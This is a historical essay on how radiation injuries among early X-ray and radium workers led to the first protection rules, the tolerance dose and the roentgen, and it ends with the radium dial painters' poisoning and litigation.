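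For people who began in 1896, the estimates are 24 percent in the United States and 13 percent in Germany. Both figures are shaky because they assume that about the same number of people entered the field each year. But the fall was large. About 15 percent of the American Roentgen Ray Society's members in 1900 eventually died of radiation injury, compared with under 8 percent of its members in 1903.

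People who supplied X-ray equipment ran more risk than people who used it on patients. In the German lists from 1905 to 1908, engineers, manufacturers and other suppliers were 2.8 times as likely as doctors to become victims later. They tested and demonstrated tubes for a living, as Frieben's patient had done.

### Martyrs or victims

Newspapers and colleagues usually described these deaths as sacrifices. The Schenectady Union reported Dally's death in 1904 under the title *Martyr to Science*, a phrase the New York Times also used. J. H. Gardiner, president of the Röntgen Society in London, told its members in 1916 that "the most active and earnest of our workers were the worst victims". The radiologist Sebastian Gilbert Scott preferred "victims" to "martyrs", because a martyr knows what is coming, and Doll agreed. Dally was arguably both, since his first injuries took him by surprise and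 he went on working after he understood them.

Two historians have argued that this language affected how people behaved. In *Suffering for Science* (2005), Rebecca Herzig describes a period when American scientists came to treat voluntary suffering as proof of devotion to science, and X-ray workers are among her main examples. If she is right, a missing finger could raise an X-ray worker's standing, while in another trade it might have suggested poor methods.

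Jeffrey Womack's *Radiation Evangelists* is mainly about X-ray and radium treatment. Womack argues that practitioners had to work before anyone understood how radiation acted on the body, and that they relied on faith in the technology when they should have treated their ignorance as an urgent problem. He also describes a kind of gentleman's agreement, in which a doctor who accepted a risk personally could feel entitled to ask patients to accept it too. Robert and Truman Abbe, for example, tried radium on their own skin before using it on others. This attitude rested on a belief that good conduct came from good character. The American Medical Association's ethical principles of 1903 were only advisory and carried no penalties.

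The claim about sacrifice is hard to reconcile with the fall in risk. If practitioners had welcomed injury or been indifferent to it, people who began in 1905 should have fared much like those who began in 1896. Part of the improvement came from better equipment, which lowered doses even for careless users, so the figures overstate how cautious people had become. Still, by 1911 a London specialist complained that small hospitals could not find doctors to run their X-ray departments, because the work was dangerous and poorly rewarded. Sacrifice evidently held little attraction for recruits, though it may have mattered more to people who were already injured and had a career to justify.

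Womack's point about character has better support. A profession that trusted its members' judgment would be expected to adopt protective equipment person by person and to put off writing rules, which is roughly what happened.

### Protection before rules

In July 1903 Guido Holzknecht and R. Grünfeld in Vienna described a lead-impregnated rubber that could shield healthy skin. That October, Albers-Schönberg reported that X-rays made male animals sterile. In 1905 F. T. Brown and A. T. Osgood, two American physicians, tested men who worked with X-rays. All those who had done extensive X-ray work for more than three years had no sperm in their semen, though none had noticed any injury to the area.

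Doll thinks the discovery heightened concern, and the dates fit. In 1905 a British visitor to a Berlin congress described the German X-ray expert as wearing a suit of armor. In Britain gloves and aprons became routine after that year, and practitioners began to enclose the tube. But lead rubber came out three months before Albers-Schönberg's paper, so fear of sterility can only have strengthened a change that burns and lawsuits had already started.

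Protection was uneven. Many tube boxes had no back, partly to let the tube cool, and rays escaped into the room through the open side. According to the International Day of Radiology's history, one engineer made about 400 fluoroscopic examinations a month from 1904 to 1924 without any protection.

Rome Vernon Wagner, a Chicago tube manufacturer, told the American Roentgen Ray Society in October 1907 that he tracked his own exposure by carrying a photographic plate in his pocket and developing it every evening to see whether it had fogged. He already had cancer and died six months later. Eleven years later, Sidney Russ, a physicist at the Middlesex Hospital in London, offered X-ray operators a similar check, using small plates in lead holders that his team calibrated.

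### From advice to printed rules

In 1903 Albers-Schönberg warned against testing tubes by hand, but his warning was only advice, and it came too late for him. He died of radiation injuries in 1921.

The first formal resolutions were about who could use X-rays. In 1905 the new German Röntgen Society declared that only physicians should examine and treat people with X-rays. The French Academy of Medicine went further in 1906 and held that anyone without a medical qualification who used X-rays on patients was practicing medicine illegally. Paul Reynier objected during the debate that courts had already ordered many doctors to pay damages for burns, so a medical degree did not guarantee safety. He wanted special training and a separate diploma, but his proposal found little support. About two-thirds of the dead in the later biographies were doctors, which supports his argument. Restricting X-rays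 to doctors protected the profession's business and may have protected some patients from quacks, but it did not limit the doses that doctors received.

In Britain, John Hall-Edwards sought more practical measures. Chronic dermatitis had crippled his left hand, and surgeons amputated it when a cancerous ulcer became unbearable. In November 1908 he spoke on X-ray dermatitis to the electrotherapeutic section of the Royal Society of Medicine. The section then voted for a committee to draw up protective rules, but there is no sign that the committee was ever formed.

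The German Röntgen Society got further. By 1912 it had a committee working on a sheet of protective rules, but the members could not yet agree on the text. They finished in 1913, and the society decided to print 10,000 copies to hang on walls. It gave them to manufacturers free of charge, a sensible way to reach users who belonged to no society. That year a Stuttgart insurance company also agreed to cover X-ray injuries to doctors and technicians as accidents. It had previously classed them as occupational disease, which it did not cover. The society suggested that premiums should match those for surgeons. Nobody inspected X-ray rooms to check whether people followed the rules.

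### The Coolidge tube and the war

William Coolidge of General Electric introduced a new kind of X-ray tube in 1913. The rays from older tubes varied because the gas inside changed. Coolidge removed nearly all the gas and got the electrons from a heated wire. The temperature of the wire set the number of electrons, and so the quantity of rays, while the voltage separately set their hardness. An operator could use the same settings every day and get about the same beam, so there was no longer a good reason to test it with a hand.

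The new tube could also produce far more radiation. It did not end injuries to radiologists, though AuntMinnie credits it with doing so. Kemerink's group found a small rise in eventual deaths among people who started radiation work around the First World War. The tube took about a decade to replace most of the older ones, and the war brought in many untrained operators, who often had primitive machines and often used fluoroscopy to save time and film.

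Russ raised the problem at a meeting of the Röntgen Society in June 1915, worried that wartime novices would suffer injuries that experienced people already knew how to avoid. The society called for everyone to adopt strict safety rules. The rules covered tubes, fluorescent screens and staff. They forbade operators to test a tube with the hand or any other part of the body, as Albers-Schönberg had advised twelve years earlier. Russ also warned of changes in the blood, which the Berlin radiologist Max Levy-Dorn had noticed in 1905 and which could end in fatal anemia.

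Doll thinks few people paid much attention to the 1915 rules, which were not enforced by inspections or penalties. The military authorities wanted as many pictures as possible. Even so, the society now had written rules to build on and a member, Russ, who was willing to push for them.

### Ironside Bruce

William Ironside Bruce, a radiologist at Charing Cross Hospital in London, had written an influential atlas of normal X-ray pictures and was one of the most admired people in the field. He died in March 1921 of aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. The Times carried a report on March 24. His obituarist called for firm steps to check "this appalling loss of life", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Ironside Bruce and the sacrifices made by the early x-ray martyrs* (2021).

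Robert Knox, a leading radiologist at King's College Hospital, replied for the profession. He wanted experts to inspect every hospital X-ray department regularly, and he announced a standing committee of radiologists, physiologists and physicists. It would study what X-rays did to tissue, especially blood, examine the equipment and its shielding, and advise on working hours and fresh air. This became the British X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, which, like the earlier bodies, could only advise. Its chairman, the physician Humphry Rolleston, paid for much of its work himself. The committee's first memorandum came out in July 1921, about four months after Bruce died. It recommended a working day of no more than seven hours and a month's holiday every year. It also had a long section on radium and dealt with exposed electric cables and toxic gases in X-ray rooms.

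Bruce's death clearly set the date, but many radiologists had died before him without any such result. Dally's death had made headlines in 1904, and Hall-Edwards had stood before his colleagues in 1908 with an arm missing. One difference was the disease, because a radiologist who saw a colleague's ruined hands could put on gloves and feel reasonably safe, but gloves do not protect bone marrow. Bruce was also well known and only in his forties, and he died when newspapers were ready to make an issue of it. The committee also had the 1915 rules as a starting point, which Hall-Edwards had lacked.

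The committee might well have been formed soon even if Bruce had not died. The American Roentgen Ray Society set up its own protection committee in 1920, the year before his death, but did not publish its recommendations until 1922.

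## The first numerical limit and the international committee, 1921 to 1937

The British committee's 1921 memorandum covered lead, cables, fresh air and holidays, but it did not state how much radiation a worker could safely receive. Nobody had a figure or an agreed unit for one. That same year, Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the government's center for measurement, began a national inspection program, according to the National Academies. Its inspectors could check the thickness of a lead screen, but they had no limit for the radiation that came through it.

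Physicists proposed a limit in 1924 and 1925, a congress agreed on a unit in 1928, and committees in Europe and the United States combined the limit and the unit in the 1930s. The resulting international limit was about 25 times the present one for workers. It was based on evidence from a few well-run X-ray departments and one worker who had stayed healthy for six years.

### One hundredth of an erythema dose

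In a lecture to the American Roentgen Ray Society in September 1924, the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed that X-ray workers could receive one hundredth of an erythema dose a month without risk of injury. The erythema dose was still the usual measure of exposure. Mutscheller called his limit a tolerance dose, one that a worker could receive indefinitely.

Mutscheller had chosen several X-ray installations that he considered typical of good practice and worked out how much radiation their staff absorbed. He had not looked for the point at which harm begins. Hermann Wintz, who ran a clinic and X-ray institute in Erlangen, Germany, described the method in the League of Nations' *Protective Measures against Dangers resulting from the Use of Radium* (1931). In a month of 200 working hours, the staff absorbed about a hundredth of an erythema dose, the amount that reddens skin in one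 sitting. At that rate a worker would need 20,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, to absorb a full erythema dose.

In effect, Mutscheller treated the dose in good departments as safe. If he had picked rooms that let through half as much radiation, the same reasoning would have halved his limit.

In 1925 the Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert, who was studying protective equipment, judged that a tenth of an erythema dose a year should involve no danger. Mutscheller's monthly figure comes to a similar 0.12 a year. In Germany, Richard Glocker and F. Kaupp took up the tolerance dose in a paper on protection, and by 1929 Glocker was assuming the same value as Mutscheller, which spread the figure but did not test it independently.

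In 1928 the English radiologist Alfred Barclay and his assistant Sidney Cox reported that one person had received 0.007 of an erythema dose a day for six years without ill effects, or about two erythema doses over a year of 300 working days. They set the tolerance dose at only 0.08 of an erythema dose a year, so they must have applied a safety factor of about 25. The size of that factor was a matter of judgment, since a single case could not show how large it should be.

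Lindell finds it surprising that 0.12, 0.1 and 0.08 are so close, because the authors apparently did not know one another and all relied on very uncertain assumptions. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barclay and Cox published in the same American journal that had carried Mutscheller's lecture three years earlier, and may have known roughly what figure to expect. A different safety margin would also have moved their result far from the other two.

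### What counted as "no harm"

Wintz was unusually open about the shortcomings of these figures. Doctors who treated patients with X-rays already used "tolerance dose" for the most that a tissue could take without visible injury, but Wintz pointed out that even half that amount left the tissue less able to withstand other strains. He thought nobody could determine exactly what dose would be truly harmless, with no effect at all on the cells. He settled for calling a dose harmless if doctors could detect no change "by available methods of clinical examination and observation", which in practice mostly meant examining the skin and counting blood cells.

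The cases of people who had been injured were of little help, because nobody had measured their doses and Wintz considered it impossible to reconstruct them. He also thought that photographic chemicals, disinfectants and bad air had contributed to their injuries. Reliable measurements had become possible only in modern departments with fully enclosed tubes, where staff were the least likely to be harmed.

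Wintz argued that the limit was safe. He wrote that under the poorer protection of earlier years, workers had received about a hundred times as much radiation, and the damage had appeared in their blood. Skin injuries and cancers had followed only after years of still higher doses. If he was right, Mutscheller's figure left a wide margin. But this argument is hard to reconcile with Wintz's own statement that the old doses could not be reconstructed.

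He also argued that the body grows used to small doses. A skin dose spread over five days had about 35 percent less effect than the same dose given in half an hour. This is true of reddening, because cells repair some of the damage between sessions, but it gave him little evidence about cancer.

The larger problem was that neither method could have detected a cancer that took two decades to develop. The X-ray workers who died of skin cancer had typically developed it about 17 years after starting work, but Barclay and Cox's case covered only six years. The modern rooms Mutscheller measured were too new for anyone to have spent a career in them.

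The estimates also left out unborn children. Between 1903 and 1907 experimenters had irradiated chicken eggs and pregnant rabbits, cats and guinea pigs. According to Klos and Rentetzi's *The Genesis of the Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis* (2026), the early experiments on embryos consistently produced stunted growth, malformations and death. When a surgeon presented such findings at a German X-ray congress in 1907, a foreign guest anxiously asked whether doctors had seen the same in children.

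Many doctors still X-rayed pregnant women. In 1924 Lars Edling, a radiologist at Lund in Sweden, recommended X-rays for diagnosing pregnancy after doing about 270 such examinations himself. In 1928 he was a deputy president of the congress that set up the international protection committee. The committee gave no specific advice on pregnancy until 1965.

### Agreeing on the roentgen

A hundredth of an erythema dose cannot be measured by looking at the skin, because anything less than the full dose produces no redness. Portmann made this objection in 1931 in *A Discussion of the Methods Used for Measuring Roentgen-Ray Applied Intensity*. The full dose was hardly clearer. One definition was the dose that caused a faint reddening or bronzing within ten to twenty days in 80 percent of patients. Another was the dose that caused a pronounced reddening in a young blonde within about five to seven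 days, or the loss of scalp hair in three weeks. The result also depended on the patient's age and complexion, the part of the body, and how well the observer saw color. Portmann compared the method to judging the heat of a flame by how brown it makes a steak.

The demand for a better way to measure radiation came mainly from doctors who treated patients. By the mid-1920s hospitals were buying high-voltage machines for treating deep tumors, and a doctor who misjudged the dose could burn a patient or leave a cancer untreated. When radiologists held their first international congress in London in 1925, they were more concerned with agreeing on a shared measurement than with protection, according to Lindell. The congress arranged for an international committee on units and asked for a decision at the next meeting, in Stockholm.

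Physicists had already proposed units based on the electric charge that X-rays set free in air, Paul Villard in France in 1908 and William Duane at Harvard in 1914. Several laboratories then built their own instruments. Portmann reports that when they compared results, the figures agreed within narrow limits of error, although the designs differed.

The Stockholm congress of July 1928 adopted the roentgen. One roentgen is the quantity of X-rays that releases one electrostatic unit of charge, or about two billion pairs of charged particles, in a cubic centimeter of air at 0°C and normal atmospheric pressure. To measure it, a physicist sends a narrow beam between two electrodes and collects the charge from a known length of the beam. A standard instrument has to be large enough for the electrons to use up their energy in the air, because any that hit the walls would distort the reading. A Swedish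 version for 200,000-volt X-rays was about 40 centimeters across.

The roentgen measures a beam's effect on air, but the energy the body absorbs also depends on the hardness of the rays, so the congress asked users to state the type of radiation along with the number. Even so, hospitals could now compare exposures without comparing how their patients' skin reacted. Standards laboratories still had to check that their roentgens matched, and in June 1931 a British and an American physicist made the first direct comparison of their countries' X-ray standards.

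### What the limit came to in roentgens

To use the roentgen for protection, researchers needed to know how many roentgens made up an erythema dose. In 1927 the German radiologist Hans Küstner collected values from different clinics. Their average was 550 in the units he used, or nearly 590 international roentgens. Wintz, and later the American protection committee, rounded this to 600 R. Mutscheller's limit in roentgens can be calculated from that figure. The second column shows the same calculation for an erythema dose of 300 R.

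| Step | Erythema dose of 600 R | Erythema dose of 300 R |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth, per month | 6 R | 3 R |
| Per day, over 30 days | 0.2 R | 0.1 R |
| Per working day, with 25 a month | 0.24 R | 0.12 R |
| Per year | 72 R | 36 R |
| Very rough modern equivalent per year | 720 mSv | 360 mSv |

The lower figure was plausible. Küstner's average was for the hard rays used in deep treatment, and softer rays redden skin at a lower exposure. Kemerink's group puts the start of reddening at 2 Gy, which is only a little over 200 R. Mutscheller later suggested 4 R a month instead of 6, to allow for softer rays. The choice of conversion figure alone could therefore halve the limit, without any new evidence about harm.

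A common unit also revealed disagreements among the published estimates. Wintz converted the estimates into roentgens per second, and the table gives several as approximate monthly totals, assuming 200 hours of work a month.

| Source of the figure | Basis | R per month |
|---|---|---|
| Schechtmann | Proposed limit, partly out of concern about ionized air in the room | 1 |
| Fricke and Beasley; Jacobson | Highest exposure measured at clinics in Cleveland and New York, with no blood changes | 2 |
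| Mutscheller | Staff at several good installations | 6 |
| Wintz | His own experience of what was safe | 70 |
| Barclay and Cox | The worker who stayed well for six years, before any safety margin | 105 |

The figures differ by a factor of about 100. Some are measurements and others are proposed limits, but a reader could have defended almost any value between 1 and 100 R a month. One radiologist at the American clinics, who worked without a lead apron and received about 5 R an hour, had blood that looked normal.

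Wintz believed that ten times Mutscheller's value was safe, but he used Mutscheller's value in his own calculations, partly because departments could meet it. He had measured the radiation in his own treatment rooms and found that it was below that level everywhere, so nobody could reject the standard as technically impossible. He also called the value harmless "with absolute certainty", which his own discussion of the word "harmless" did not support.

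### Stockholm, 1928

The Stockholm congress also created the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, now the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). G. W. C. Kaye, a physicist at the National Physical Laboratory who had served on the British committee of 1921, did much of the preparation. The 1925 congress had asked him to find physicists who might be interested in protection. In the United States he found Lauriston Taylor, who in 1927 had joined the Bureau of Standards, the American counterpart of Kaye's laboratory.

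Taylor, a 25-year-old physicist, had expected to study X-ray spectra at the Bureau. But the head of the X-ray program left within a week of his arrival and the head of the section about two weeks later, so Taylor had to build a program for measuring X-ray doses in a poorly equipped laboratory with nobody to guide him (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, 2025, *Lauriston Taylor*). A year later he represented the Bureau in Stockholm.

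The national delegations arrived without a common position. Taylor recalled that the United States had three committees on measurement and protection, which were made up of the same nine or ten people in different combinations and sometimes reached different conclusions. Germany had at least two groups that disagreed. The British brought a complete proposal based on their 1921 rules, and the Swedes brought a similar one.

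Kaye, Taylor, the British physician Stanley Melville and Gustav Grossmann, a German physicist from the equipment maker Siemens, tried to settle their differences in a corner of Stockholm City Hall during the opening reception. Grossmann was uneasy about leaving his wife alone, and the talks went badly until Taylor asked her to dance. By the time Kaye signaled for Taylor to come back, the others had made progress.

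The committee had seven members, four of them physicists. Sievert was chairman as a courtesy to the host country, but Kaye ran it in practice. Kaye and Melville were honorary secretaries, and the other members were Taylor, Grossmann, Iser Solomon of Paris and Giulio Ceresole of Venice. Taylor could not remember ever seeing Ceresole. Earlier campaigners such as Hall-Edwards had spoken as injured doctors, whereas the new committee's leading members knew about measurement and shielding. One of them worked for a company that sold X-ray machines.

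Its first advice contained 41 short paragraphs and no dose limit. It began with the claim that adequate protection and suitable working conditions could avoid the dangers of overexposure, and it made the heads of departments responsible for providing them. The main points were:

- Full-time X-ray and radium workers should have the hours and holidays that the British had recommended in 1921, but with a five-day week. They should spend their days off outdoors as much as possible.
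- X-ray rooms should be above ground, with windows and enough ventilation to change the air ten times an hour.
- The lead around a tube should be at least 1 millimeter thick for machines of up to 75,000 volts, 2.5 millimeters for 150,000 volts and 5 millimeters for 225,000 volts.
- A fluorescent screen placed where the operator normally stood should show no appreciable glow to a rested eye in the dark.
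- Workers should handle radium with long forceps, preferably wooden, and store it behind thick lead.

Doctors expected the advice on hours and fresh air to help protect workers, alongside the specified thicknesses of lead. Shorter hours reduced exposure. The committee's members also feared aplastic anemia, the disease that had killed Ironside Bruce, and believed that rest and sunlight made people more resistant to the infections that came with it.

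One paragraph on radium recommended temporary staff for unskilled work, especially nurses and those who prepared radium for treatment, and limited them to six months. This kept each person's dose down, which was a sensible precaution if a dose below some threshold did no harm. But it did not reduce the total exposure, and it moved part of the danger to people who had less say in the rules.

The committee had no legal authority. Taylor's laboratory published the advice for American readers in the Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray and Radium Protection* (1929), which described it as "recommendations (not fixed rules)". Governments could do more. Italy and the Soviet Union had issued protection rules in 1925. Denmark had required licenses for X-ray work in 1907, though few people seem to have taken any notice, and it passed a law on X-rays in 1930.

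The committee also had few resources. Before the Second World War it met only at the radiology congresses, about every three years, and Kaye carried on its work by letter between meetings. The ICRP dates its first grant to 1960 and its first full-time paid secretary to 1962.

### Taylor's committee

Before the delegates went home, Kaye asked them to organize protection work in their own countries. Taylor began doing so at once. The American Advisory Committee on X-Ray and Radium Protection first met on September 18, 1929, at the Pennsylvania Hotel in New York. It later became the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements.

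The new committee ended the overlap among the three earlier ones by bringing their sponsors together. Each radiological society named a physicist and a radiologist, the American Medical Association named one member, and X-ray manufacturers elected two, including William Coolidge of General Electric, whose tube had made steady beams possible. Coolidge chaired the first two meetings and then passed the job to Taylor, on the grounds that the government was paying for much of the work. Taylor kept it until 1977.

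Nobody had defined the arrangement between the advisory committee and the Bureau of Standards, which made it convenient. Taylor admitted that he was never sure whom the committee advised. The Bureau had $30,000 a year for radiation work, more than it could spend in the first year. The committee's reports circulated widely because the Bureau printed them as government handbooks, but they "officially carried no weight whatever". Members insisted that they did not answer to the Bureau, although their chairman worked there. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi write that the boundary between government and private roles was often blurred. From the late 1960s, critics accused Taylor's committees of serving the nuclear industry.

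The arrangement had the advantage of producing rules quickly. The Bureau of Standards published the first American handbook, *X-Ray Protection*, in May 1931, less than two years after the first meeting. Manufacturers who had helped write the rules were presumably more likely to build machines that met them.

In the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981), Taylor called radiologists' decision to seek help from government laboratories "almost an act of desperation". Radiologists feared that if they could not control X-rays, the danger to themselves and their staff might force them to stop using the rays. They had a professional interest in a limit that made the work safe enough to continue, and Mutscheller's method would produce that kind of limit.

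### Two limits from one figure

The international committee met again in Paris in 1931 and left most of its advice unchanged. It added that X-ray and radium workers should have medical and blood examinations before they started and at least twice a year afterward. The results would decide whether a person could take up or continue the work. The tests could catch damage to the bone marrow, but Lindell notes that they also helped employers turn away anyone whose blood might later support a compensation claim.

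The committee adopted the first international limit at its next meeting, in Zürich, on July 26, 1934, using wording Kaye had proposed in a letter the month before. On the evidence available, it judged that a person in normal health and satisfactory working conditions could tolerate about 0.2 R a day. It got this figure by dividing Mutscheller's 6 R a month by 25 working days, which gives 0.24, and rounding down.

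Taylor's committee started from the same 6 R and settled on 0.1 R a day. Its members wanted to be cautious, particularly about softer rays, and they thought the estimate too uncertain to justify even the precision of 0.2. The two committees had rounded the same number differently, which left American workers with half the international limit. Lindell estimated that the international limit was equivalent to about 500 mSv a year and the American one to about 250.

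Sources date the American limit to either 1934 or 1936. Lindell, who drew heavily on Taylor's histories and knew him well, gives 1934. The figure appears in the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection*, which Taylor signed in February 1936 and the government issued that July. The committee probably settled on the number in 1934, and it reached users of the general X-ray handbook in 1936.

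The number was easy to miss in that handbook. It appeared in parentheses in a paragraph on machines above 225,000 volts, for which the committee admitted that it lacked exact information. Designers were to use it to work out how much lead to put around the tube. For ordinary machines, the handbook listed lead thicknesses. The thicknesses for machines up to 225,000 volts were the same as in 1928, so the dose limit did not change their shielding.

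Wintz calculated how much lead would reduce the beam to Mutscheller's level one meter from a tube running at a typical current. At 150,000 volts it took 2.3 millimeters, and the committee's rule required 2.5. At 200,000 volts it took 4 millimeters, exactly what the rule required. The limit and the lead table both reflected what good departments already did.

A dose limit was more useful than the 1928 table for unusual equipment. The table based lead thickness only on voltage, but a tube carrying ten times the current gives off ten times the radiation. With the limit, an engineer could calculate the extra lead needed, which at 100,000 volts was about 0.7 millimeters for each tenfold increase in current.

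Nobody had to compare a worker's actual dose with the limit. Under the 1936 rules, each worker wore a small dental X-ray film, half covered with lead foil, on the chest for 15 working days at least every four months. If the uncovered half darkened appreciably, the department had to find the cause. The test did not convert the darkening into a dose in roentgens. Workers were also supposed to have a blood count every two months and four weeks' vacation a year, and they had to sign a statement that they understood the rules. The committee had no inspectors or penalties to enforce these rules.

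Politics affected the international committee as well. Hermann Behnken, a physicist at the German national standards laboratory, came to Zürich in Grossmann's place and told Taylor that Grossmann had been replaced because he was Jewish. The Swiss, as hosts, sent four of the eleven people present. The members responded by writing rules that let the committee itself decide which countries and national laboratories to invite, but Behnken stayed on as the German member.

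At the Chicago congress of 1937, the units committee extended the roentgen to the gamma rays that radium gives off, so the limit of 0.2 R a day now clearly covered people who worked near radium. Radium that had entered the body still needed a separate limit. With war approaching, Kaye asked Taylor to look after the international committee until it could meet again. Kaye died in 1941, and when the work resumed, Taylor and Sievert were the only original members left.

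## People who did not write the rules, 1917 to 1970

By 1937, radium that young women had swallowed at work had killed or disabled dozens of them, but there was still no limit for radium inside the body. The physicists and radiologists who wrote the protection rules were thinking mainly of workplaces like their own. Other people decided how much exposure factory painters, patients, children in shoe shops and pregnant women received.

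### Brushes and bones

In 1917 the company that became the U.S. Radium Corporation moved to a larger plant in Orange, New Jersey, to make luminous dials for the armed forces and for watches. The paint glowed because it contained a trace of radium, which emits alpha particles, and zinc sulfide, which flashes when they hit it. Alpha particles travel only a fraction of a millimeter in flesh. As many as 250 women, some only 15 years old, applied the paint. Small numerals needed a sharp brush, so the women shaped the bristles to a point with their lips and swallowed a little paint each time.

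Frederick Flinn, a professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University whom the company hired in 1925, tried to measure how much. He went to a factory where the painters pointed their brushes with a cloth and collected the cloths for a week. A painter who used her lips instead, he concluded, could swallow 500 milligrams of paint a day. Rowland (1994), who directed Argonne National Laboratory's long study of people with radium in their bodies, reports two estimates of the paint's strength. One puts that daily amount at 2.5 microcuries of radium and the other at 13 to 17. (A microcurie is a unit of radioactivity, and one microcurie of radium weighs a millionth of a gram.)

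About a fifth of the radium in swallowed paint passes into the blood. Radium is chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds it into bone. Most of it later leaves the body. Researchers at Argonne worked out the rate by studying psychiatric patients in Illinois whom doctors had injected with known amounts of radium around 1930. The fraction still in the body after *t* days was about 0.54 × *t*^−0.52, or 2.5 percent after a year and 0.5 percent after twenty years. What remains is in the skeleton, where it emits alpha particles into nearby cells for the rest of the person's life.

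### Radium jaw

Grace Fryer painted dials in Orange from 1917 to 1920 and then took another job. In 1924 she went to a dentist, Theodor Blum, who found her jaw wasting away. That year Blum published a description of a stubborn bone infection in a dial painter and called it "radium jaw". Lambert writes that Blum blamed phosphorus, but *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) reports that he immediately suspected the paintbrushes, which fits the name better. In 1925 Frederick Hoffman, an insurance statistician whom the New Jersey Consumers' League had asked for help, counted 5 dead and 12 living women with similar symptoms.

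Harrison Martland, the county's chief medical examiner, proved that the radium was inside the workers. He first examined the company's chemist, Edwin Leman, who died of aplastic anemia in June 1925, and found radium in his organs. Martland then tested Sarah Maillefer, a seriously ill painter, by holding an electroscope 18 inches above her chest. Its charged metal leaf sinks faster when radiation makes the air around it conduct. He also had her breathe into the instrument, because radium in the body turns into radon gas, and the lungs exhale some of it. Both tests were positive. She died two days later, and he burned samples of her bone to ash to measure the radium in them.

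Martland at first thought, wrongly, that radium collected mainly in the marrow, spleen and liver. At a meeting in October 1925 Flinn told him, correctly, that he had measured it chiefly in the mineral part of the bone. But in 1926 Flinn wrongly concluded that dial painting carried no industrial hazard, although five Orange painters had died of something he could not identify. He changed his mind only after studying a Connecticut painter whose thigh bone had broken when she tripped without falling, and whose body held about 100 microcuries.

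By 1929 Martland and a colleague had found two bone cancers among 15 women whose deaths they attributed to radium. By 1931 he had found five cases among 18 dead workers from the Orange plant. Bone cancer is so rare that chance could hardly explain these numbers.

### The company's defense

In 1924 U.S. Radium's president, Arthur Roeder, asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard to investigate. Drinker and two colleagues, Katherine Drinker and William Castle, found radium dust throughout the plant and painters who glowed in the dark. Their report in June named radium as the likely cause of the painters' illness and urged precautions. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013), Roeder insisted that the women had caught an infection elsewhere and threatened to sue if the Drinkers published. The company gave New Jersey's labor department an altered version of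 the report, in which "every girl is in perfect condition". Alice Hamilton, a colleague at Harvard, learned of this through the Consumers' League and told the Drinkers, who published in 1925 despite the threat.

The state labor commissioner then ordered the company to carry out all of Drinker's recommendations. The plant had closed by 1926. The Harvard account attributes the closure to the order, while Rowland says bad publicity had made it hard to find workers.

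The company's president was still defending it in June 1928, in a letter to New York City's health commissioner. He wrote that the firm had kindly hired "cripples" and other people unfit for other work, and that the public now blamed radium for whatever they suffered from. He also said the firm had a perfect legal defense, partly because the women had sued too late. Fryer had left in 1920 and fell ill years later, so the slow onset of the disease helped the company in court.

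Raymond Berry, a young lawyer, had sued in 1927 for Fryer and four others. To strengthen the case he persuaded the family of Amelia Maggia, a painter who had died in 1922, to have her body exhumed. It contained 48.4 micrograms of radium. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had calibrated radium at the Bureau of Standards, tested the five women's breath and testified that it made an electroscope's leaf fall at least twice as fast as normal. The company's lawyer got her to estimate the amount as a thousandth of a millimicrogram, which sounded trivial, and to agree that she was a housewife who had not worked in a laboratory for five years. Three days before the hearing, the company's own experts had examined the women and found nothing.

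The company asked for a delay because its experts would be abroad that summer. Newspapers accused it of waiting for the women to die, and it settled on June 4, 1928, without admitting liability. In November it arranged another examination, and this time the physicist Gioacchino Failla declared all five women radioactive.

A Labor Department survey of 31 plants, published in 1929, identified 42 people with radium poisoning, 23 of whom had died. Thirty-three of the 42 were dial painters, and all 33 had used their lips to point their brushes. The survey suggested that the public did not need radium dials and that the government should prohibit them, but the dials remained on sale for decades.

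### Chemists behind lead

According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, the chemists at the Orange plant had better equipment than the painters, using lead screens, tongs and masks, and the company had produced literature on radium's "injurious effects". Starting in January 1922, health officials spent 18 months studying 12 people who measured radium at the Bureau of Standards. They tested the staff's blood, used dental film to find which parts of the body received the most radiation, and recommended fans to clear radon from the air. Nobody made a similar study of the painters until some had died.

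This contrast is the best evidence that the company knew of the danger, but it is weaker than it seems. Screens and tongs protect against rays from outside the body, which most experts thought of as the danger from radium. Even the officials who studied the Bureau's staff and suspected damage to bone marrow did not see that swallowed radium would lodge in bone. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised U.S. Radium, took radium by mouth to see how quickly his body would get rid of it. Ignorance can therefore explain much of what happened before 1924, but not the altered report.

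The screens did not protect all the chemists. Four of the 18 deaths on Martland's 1931 list were male chemists with anemia. When researchers exhumed one of the 18 in 1969, they found almost no radium in the body, which suggests that gamma rays from the laboratory's radium stock caused the death. Sabin von Sochocky, the physician who invented the paint and helped found the company, died of radium poisoning in 1928.

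Marie Curie knew as much about radium as anyone. Rentetzi (2017), in *Marie Curie and the perils in radium*, disputes the popular story that she neglected its dangers out of devotion to science. Curie advised her laboratory staff to have regular blood tests, exercise and get fresh air. In 1925 she and the French Academy of Medicine pressed for lead screens and blood tests in the radium industry. French dial painters used small cotton-tipped sticks, so they had no reason to lick their tools.

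Curie was less careful with herself. She burned her fingers preparing radium standards with bare hands and had four operations for cataracts. Malone, in *X-rays for medical imaging*, writes that she tended to blame her illnesses on her exposure to X-rays during the First World War, when she organized mobile units and hospital rooms that examined more than a million soldiers. She would not discuss with laboratory colleagues whether radium was responsible, though once, nearly blind and on her way home, she wondered about it aloud. Curie could see the need for rules in a laboratory full of younger people and still exempt herself. She died of aplastic anemia in 1934, aged 66, and because she had received heavy doses of radiation from both radium and X-rays, nobody can say which caused it.

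### Radium by the bottle

While the painters were swallowing radium by accident, other people were buying it as medicine. The Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh, the largest American producer, sold radium solutions for drinking and injection and published a journal, *Radium*, in which physicians reported their results. The American Medical Association approved such products in 1914 and withdrew its approval in 1932. One New York physician, C. Everett Field, claimed in 1926 to have given 6,000 intravenous radium treatments over the previous 12 years.

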